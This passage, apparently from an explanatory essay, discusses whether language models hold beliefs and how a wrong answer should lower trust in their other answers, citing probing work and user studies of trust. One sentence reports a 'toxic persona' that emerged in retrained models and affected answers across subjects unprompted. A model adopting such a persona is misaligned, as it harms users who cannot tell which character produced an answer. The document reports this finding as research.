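| Accuracy | Identify true statements on subjects the model should know | Some early probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% once the statements included negations |
| Coherence | Treat negations, combinations and rewordings consistently | Dies and colleagues found small but nearly universal departures |
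| Uniformity | Represent truth in the same way across subjects | Truth seemed to have different directions in the activations even for positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | Help determine what the model writes | Researchers can alter the representation and see whether the answers change, but have no comprehensive test across tasks |

How far a loss of trust should spread depends especially on uniformity, meaning whether the model uses the same representation of truth for every subject. If it does, damage to that representation could affect all its answers. A failure in arithmetic would reveal less about its answers on city locations, and vice versa, if the model tracked truth differently in the two subjects. Most of the probes that Cohen and colleagues trained failed outside their own question sets, which suggests separate representations, but a better method might find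 a common one.

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement has roots in the work of the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who held that nobody can attribute beliefs to a subject unless those beliefs are largely coherent. On this view, a model whose answers constantly contradicted each other would have no beliefs, rather than many conflicting ones.

Hofweber and colleagues consider whether a model ought to be coherent at all. They call a system irrational if it fails to meet the standards of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if those standards don't apply to it, as with a toaster. Even something that contains information may have no beliefs or knowledge. Examples are a dictionary and snow that holds the tracks of passing animals.

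Some researchers argue that a state counts as a belief only if being false would by itself make it defective. In a model trained only to predict text, internal states serve their purpose if they help predict the text, which contains many contradictions. On their view, such a model has no beliefs and no obligation to be coherent. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give its states a new purpose, and then standards of coherence apply. The researchers acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, so training may not connect the model to the truth closely enough.

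Even if a model trained to be truthful ought to be coherent, its contradictions are hard to interpret, because they could come from failures of rationality or from learning contradictory text accurately. Hofweber and colleagues also argue that standards for revising beliefs over time don't yet apply to many current models. A developer can correct a model's false belief by changing its weights, but the model isn't then revising the belief in response to evidence. So even if a contradiction shows that a model's answers should change, the developer may have to change them.

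### Divided beliefs in people

Comparing models with people can make human beliefs seem more unified than they are. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalled thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. He suggested that his beliefs had been split into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest.

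Robert Stalnaker developed a similar idea in his 1984 book *Inquiry*. A person may have several belief states, each coherent on its own, and act on different ones in different contexts. Reasoning can consist of combining information that the person already had in separate states. On this account, people who contradict themselves can still have beliefs, but they have not combined them.

In his 2008 paper *Seeing and Believing*, Andy Egan argued that such divisions can be useful. If people form some beliefs automatically and these are sometimes wrong, keeping beliefs partly separate stops one mistake from affecting everything else they think.

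The same reasoning applies to lowering trust after a wrong answer. If a model calculated the clockmaker's age at death from a stored birth year, a wrong birth year would make the age wrong too. If it learned the age separately, from an obituary, the age could still be right. A false answer could therefore justify a larger loss of trust in the answers that follow from it if the model draws on a single set of beliefs. Beliefs stored separately are more likely to contradict each other, but storing them that way can also limit how far an error spreads.

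When Lewis noticed that his fragments conflicted, he changed his mind and kept the new belief. A model can consider two conflicting answers if both are in the same conversation, but the bare model doesn't keep any revision after the conversation ends, because it starts the next one with the same weights.

### Which entity would hold the beliefs

If a model has beliefs, they might belong to its weights, to the model in one conversation, or to a character it plays. In each case, doubt about one answer would bear on a different set of other answers.

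Smolin and Wilder compared the first two possibilities using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case several times, without telling it to settle on a probability. They then drew several separate probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. With 30 cases, this gave 750 estimates for each model in each area. If only the weights mattered, estimates that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than estimates that followed different reasoning about the same case.

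Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case. This share doesn't show whether the estimates were far apart. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, which suggests that the weights also contribute, but answers from the same piece of reasoning generally gave better predictions.

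If a model's reasoning leads it to express doubt about 1761, some of that doubt may therefore come from the conversation. The clockmaker's biographer could check by asking about 1761 in several new conversations with memory off. If the doubt keeps returning, it probably reflects something in the weights and is more relevant to the model's other answers.

Beliefs might instead belong to a persona, a character the model adopts through training or because of the text it is given. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model first learns many personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, with its own goals, beliefs and values. On this account, what the model says in one role may reveal little about its answers in another. If a novelist asks it to play a clockmaker who lies about his age, those lies are no reason to distrust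 a biography the model writes as the Assistant.

That inference is less safe if nobody asked the model to play a role. Researchers found a "toxic persona" in retrained models that affected answers on many subjects without any such request. A user may not know which persona produced an answer, or whether the same one will produce the next.

### Discounts and demands for revision

Errors can be correlated in things that have no beliefs. If two museum labels take their dates from the same unreliable almanac, an error on one is a reason to check the other. Discounting one of a model's answers because another is wrong requires only that the errors be correlated, meaning that one answer is right less often when the other is wrong. Readers can therefore discount a model's answers without deciding whether it has beliefs, but either way they need to find out how strongly its errors are correlated.

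To reconcile two conflicting answers, a model needs access to both and some way to tell which is wrong. To improve later answers, the correction must also change the information the model uses to produce them.

A user can provide this access by putting both dates in one conversation, and can then test how far a correction spreads. Suppose the model changes the birth year from 1728 to 1711 and still gives 1790 for the death. The biographer can ask how old the clockmaker was when he died. If the model says 62, the correction has not affected its answer about his age. If it says about 79, the correction has spread at least that far, but the model may still give 1728 in a new conversation.

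Changing a model's weights could make a correction last, but related answers may still not change as they should. Hofweber and colleagues report that, in companion experiments, current methods of revising models' beliefs fell far short of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. A company can still set consistency as a goal for its product without supposing that the product has beliefs, much as a shop can require its website and catalogue to show the same price.

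Reconciling two answers improves their accuracy only if the model can identify which one is wrong. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, each date had a 37.5% chance of being right, given that the answers 1728 and 1725 conflicted. There is therefore a 75% chance that exactly one date is right and a 25% chance that neither is.

| How the model chooses which date to keep | Chance that the date it keeps is right |
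|---|---|
| At random | 37.5% |
| It picks the right date 80% of the time when there is one | 60% |
| It always picks the right date when there is one | 75% |

In all three cases, the model could replace the other date with one that fits, so the new account would look equally coherent in each. An apology and a more plausible date therefore give the biographer little reason to trust the new account. If the model quotes an entry in the parish register that the biographer can check, they can find out whether the date is right.

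## How people carry trust from one answer to another

The discounts calculated for the clockmaker's biographer assume someone who applies Bayes' rule. Most users instead see a model get something right or wrong and form an impression of where else it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made the first large measurement of these impressions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They call the underlying pattern the human generalization function, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after the person has seen how it answered another.

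Each person in the survey read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get it right. The person then saw a model's answer to a second question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and keeping track of soccer players who swap positions. In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, the second answer usually didn't change the estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. As a result, the full set of 18,972 judgments contains more revised estimates than random pairs would have produced.

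BERT distinguished the pairs that changed people's beliefs from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method based only on whether the model had answered the second question correctly. For random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This difference is reasonable because errors should matter more than successes if a model is usually right. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably affect trust in an answer about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect trust in basic arithmetic.

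The respondents came closer to discounting by shared cause than to trusting the model less about everything, which would have changed nearly every estimate, or judging each answer alone, which would have changed almost none. But they had to guess from the wording which questions shared a cause, and some of their guesses were wrong. After a correct calculation in economics, people became more confident that the model could do a simple sum, but Llama-2 70B got the sum wrong. The same model correctly tracked the players through one soccer match but not through another that differed only slightly.

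### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues explain with an example how such guesses can make a better model less useful. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. A user tries both and correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic. The second seems good at mathematics in general, so the user gives it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

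| Model | Questions the user hands over | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Arithmetic and multivariable calculus | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The second model can answer everything the first can and more, but a third of the answers the user gets from it are wrong. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful, because the second model's 200 right answers minus its 100 wrong ones equal the first model's 100 right answers. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the second model has no net value to this user, while the first is still worth 100.

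To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. They scored each answer as follows:

score = b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

The probability a person gives to the model being right is b, and α is the weight on mistakes. The person should hand a question to the model only if b is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers divided the total score by the highest possible score, so someone who predicted perfectly when the model would be right would score 1.

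| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%, though there it was only about one percentage point behind the best model. At 99%, wrong answers carry nearly all the weight, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. That doubt was similar across models, because people gave every model a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would expect from an unnamed model, and people who knew they were using GPT-4 might have had different ones. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse when people use it, but these scores are weak evidence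 that this often happens.

### Mistakes on questions that people find easy

Among people, someone who fails an easy mathematics problem will probably fail a hard one too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether users apply the same reasoning to AI, whose abilities are more uneven. They call this human projection and write it as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

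A user with a λ of 0 doesn't project human difficulty onto AI at all, and one with a λ of 1 assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for AI as for people.

The researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, and its accuracy on a problem was almost unrelated to how many people failed it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that more people failed. Their confidence in it fell by about 0.32 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed, roughly half as much as their confidence in a randomly chosen person.

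Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw its result on a different problem, and made a new estimate. Trust fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. Difficulty made less difference for failures. According to the study's regressions, trust fell about five points more when ChatGPT failed one of the easiest problems instead of one of the hardest, and rose about 13 points more when it solved one of the hardest instead of one of the easiest.

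Neither adjustment was justified for this model, because what people find hard did not predict what it would get wrong. If the model's abilities in arithmetic and translation are unrelated, the biographer would make the same mistake by taking one wrong sum as a sign that it can't translate a Latin inscription.

Experience doesn't fully correct the habit. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, learning each time whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would solve 72% of an equal mix, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. By the end, 34% of participants were choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with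 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect outside mathematics, using a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its failures, choosing pairs of answers that other parents had rated equally useless. In their illustration, someone asks which car seat to buy. One answer explains where to install a car seat, and the other discusses brands of baby food. Parents who saw the stranger kind of answer lost considerably more trust, and 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind.

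The researchers regard the extra loss of trust as a mistake, since the chatbot was highly accurate overall. They are probably right about this chatbot, but equally useless answers can come from different faults. If the strange answers came from a search that often retrieved the wrong page, and the reasonable ones from an occasional misreading, the parents would have been right to lose more trust over the strange ones.

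A later experiment did not find that errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

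The two findings may be compatible. An extra five points of lost trust, as in the mathematics experiment, would lower the expected value of a $0.50 reward by 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues' result is uncertain enough to allow a difference of that size. In their survey, easy errors also lowered participants' expectations of how useful AI would be more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). Their result may also be weaker because participants saw ten attempts, arranged to make the pattern of errors easy to notice, and so had less need to guess where the AI would fail from what people find hard.

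### From one kind of work to another

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three kinds of tasks with the same simulated AI. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, learned the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

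Participants who finished one task with ten points more confidence in the AI began the next with about three or four points more, depending on the statistical method. Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who starts afresh with each task, and conclude that the carry-over is a bias. But starting afresh is right only if accuracy on one task reveals nothing about accuracy on another. If accuracy varies equally on both tasks and the two are related in a straight line, the best starting belief is

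average accuracy on the new task + r × (belief about the old task − average accuracy on the old task)

Here r is the correlation between the two accuracies across all the AI systems the user might be using. Carrying over three points in ten is exactly right if r is 0.3. Since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, r is probably above zero for someone who, like these participants, doesn't know which model they are using. It should be much closer to zero for someone who already knows the model's record.

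In this experiment, the carry-over made people's estimates worse. After a task with 90% accuracy, the next task had an accuracy of 30% or 60%, which averages to 45%. After a task with 30% accuracy, the next averaged 75%. Someone who knew the design should have lowered their expectations after a good task and raised them after a bad one. The participants had no way to know the design, so the result doesn't show that they were irrational.

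Part of the measured carry-over may also be general optimism. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation began tasks with about eight points more confidence in the AI. Such people would tend to finish one task and begin the next with high estimates even if they carried nothing over. The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between people, but only roughly, because each person changed tasks only twice. However, when they left participants' closing estimates out of the analysis, the accuracy they had scripted for one task still predicted starting beliefs in the next, so some of the carry-over was real.

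Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule requires. The researchers calculated the required change as

change = (result − belief) ÷ (n + t)

The result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is the number of answers that would carry as much weight as the person's initial belief. Suppose someone starts at 60%, with an n of 9, and the first answer is wrong. Their belief should fall by 60 ÷ (9 + 1) = 6 points, but at the observed rate it would fall by about three. If 30% to 43% of that three-point fall carried over, they would begin the next task with about one point less trust. They should have carried over all six points if they thought one level of reliability governed every task, or none if they judged each task separately.

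The figure of one half depends on n, which the researchers worked out by asking participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. People therefore moved about half as far as their own predictions implied. More generally, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) points out that when people don't know how a source produces its messages (its data-generating process, or DGP), there is no single correct Bayesian answer without further assumptions about how they think the source works.

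These cautious revisions seem to conflict with algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes and judge its mistakes more harshly than a human adviser's. Researchers have also found algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm to human judgment. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%, while bids for a $0.50 reward fell only from $0.27 to $0.21. For someone who doesn't mind risk, those bids imply a 54% and a 42% chance of success. Bids may have been low even after a single error because participants disliked risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt. Neither this experiment nor the one by Biswas and colleagues compared the AI with a human adviser, so they don't rule out a harsher standard for machines.

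Distrust can also spread beyond the system that failed. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. A shared-cause discount would justify this wider distrust only if the systems tended to fail together. Different language models share some errors, but they often make different ones, as the comparison of Qwen and Llama models showed.

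### Forgetting an error in one's own field

The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described the opposite failing in a speech about the news media. A reader finds that a newspaper article on a subject they know well is hopelessly wrong, then turns the page and reads about foreign affairs as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Nielsen applies the idea to AI in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*.

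Crichton offered no data. He contrasted newspaper readers with courts that apply *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (false in one thing, false in everything), and concluded that when one page is wrong, the others are almost certainly not worth reading. This single-source view has the same weakness for newspapers as for language models. The physics and foreign pages share editors and deadlines but usually have different reporters, so an error in one is some reason to doubt the other but not enough to dismiss it.

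People may trust a model too much outside their own field partly because they notice errors mainly on subjects they know. This can happen even if they remember every error they notice. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right about both clocks and medicine, and someone who knows clocks but not medicine notices nine in ten of its errors about clocks and one in ten of its medical errors. Out of 100 answers on each subject, they will notice 18 errors about clocks and two about medicine. If they assume the other answers are correct, the model will appear to be 82% accurate on clocks and 98% accurate on medicine. They can avoid this by counting only the answers they were able to check and treating the rest as unknown.

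The experiments on trust don't test Crichton's effect directly. Vafa and colleagues' respondents had just seen the other answer when they left an estimate unchanged, so they probably thought that answer was irrelevant rather than forgot it. Biswas and colleagues' participants carried over part of what they had learned, which is evidence against complete forgetting, at least within one session. But they learned the correct answer in every round, which newspaper readers and chatbot users rarely do.

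### When a model admits doubt

A hedge might make the whole reply seem shaky, or it might make the plain statements around it seem safer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest large experiment, in which 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer. The answer was either right or wrong, and was about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and said how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

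Among people who saw a sign of confidence, that sign affected how accurate they thought an answer was about as much as whether the answer was correct. On a five-point scale, they rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 on average and those marked low confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62.

Learning the truth had a much larger effect. Trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out to be wrong. Trust fell further after a wrong answer if the chatbot had seemed confident, which fits the idea that hedging can protect a model's reputation when its answer proves wrong. However, high-confidence answers generally made a better first impression, so a larger fall did not necessarily leave people with less trust. A single rating of the chatbot can't show whether people had stopped believing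 its confident answers in particular or all its answers equally.

Each participant saw only one answer, so the experiment could not measure how a hedge on one answer changes trust in another that has none. None of the other experiments here set out to measure this either, but the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Well-placed hedges made people slightly less likely to accept correct moves that had no hedge, and badly placed hedges made them slightly more likely to accept wrong moves that had none. A hedge may therefore lower trust in other answers in some cases and raise it in others, but the moves in the two comparisons differed in more than their hedges.

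A chatbot's uncertainty can also make users doubt their own judgment. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people became less confident in their own final answers when they saw the chatbot's uncertainty about its whole answer or about each step of its reasoning, but not when they saw individual uncertain words highlighted.

When a model hedges one answer, how much people doubt its other answers may depend on what they think the hedge means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the response that was accurate. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Suppose the model gives the biographer five dates and says it is 60% confident in the workshop date. A reader who takes this as the chance that the workshop date is right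 will check that date first, while one who takes it as the share of the whole reply that is accurate will expect two of the five dates to be wrong, without knowing which.
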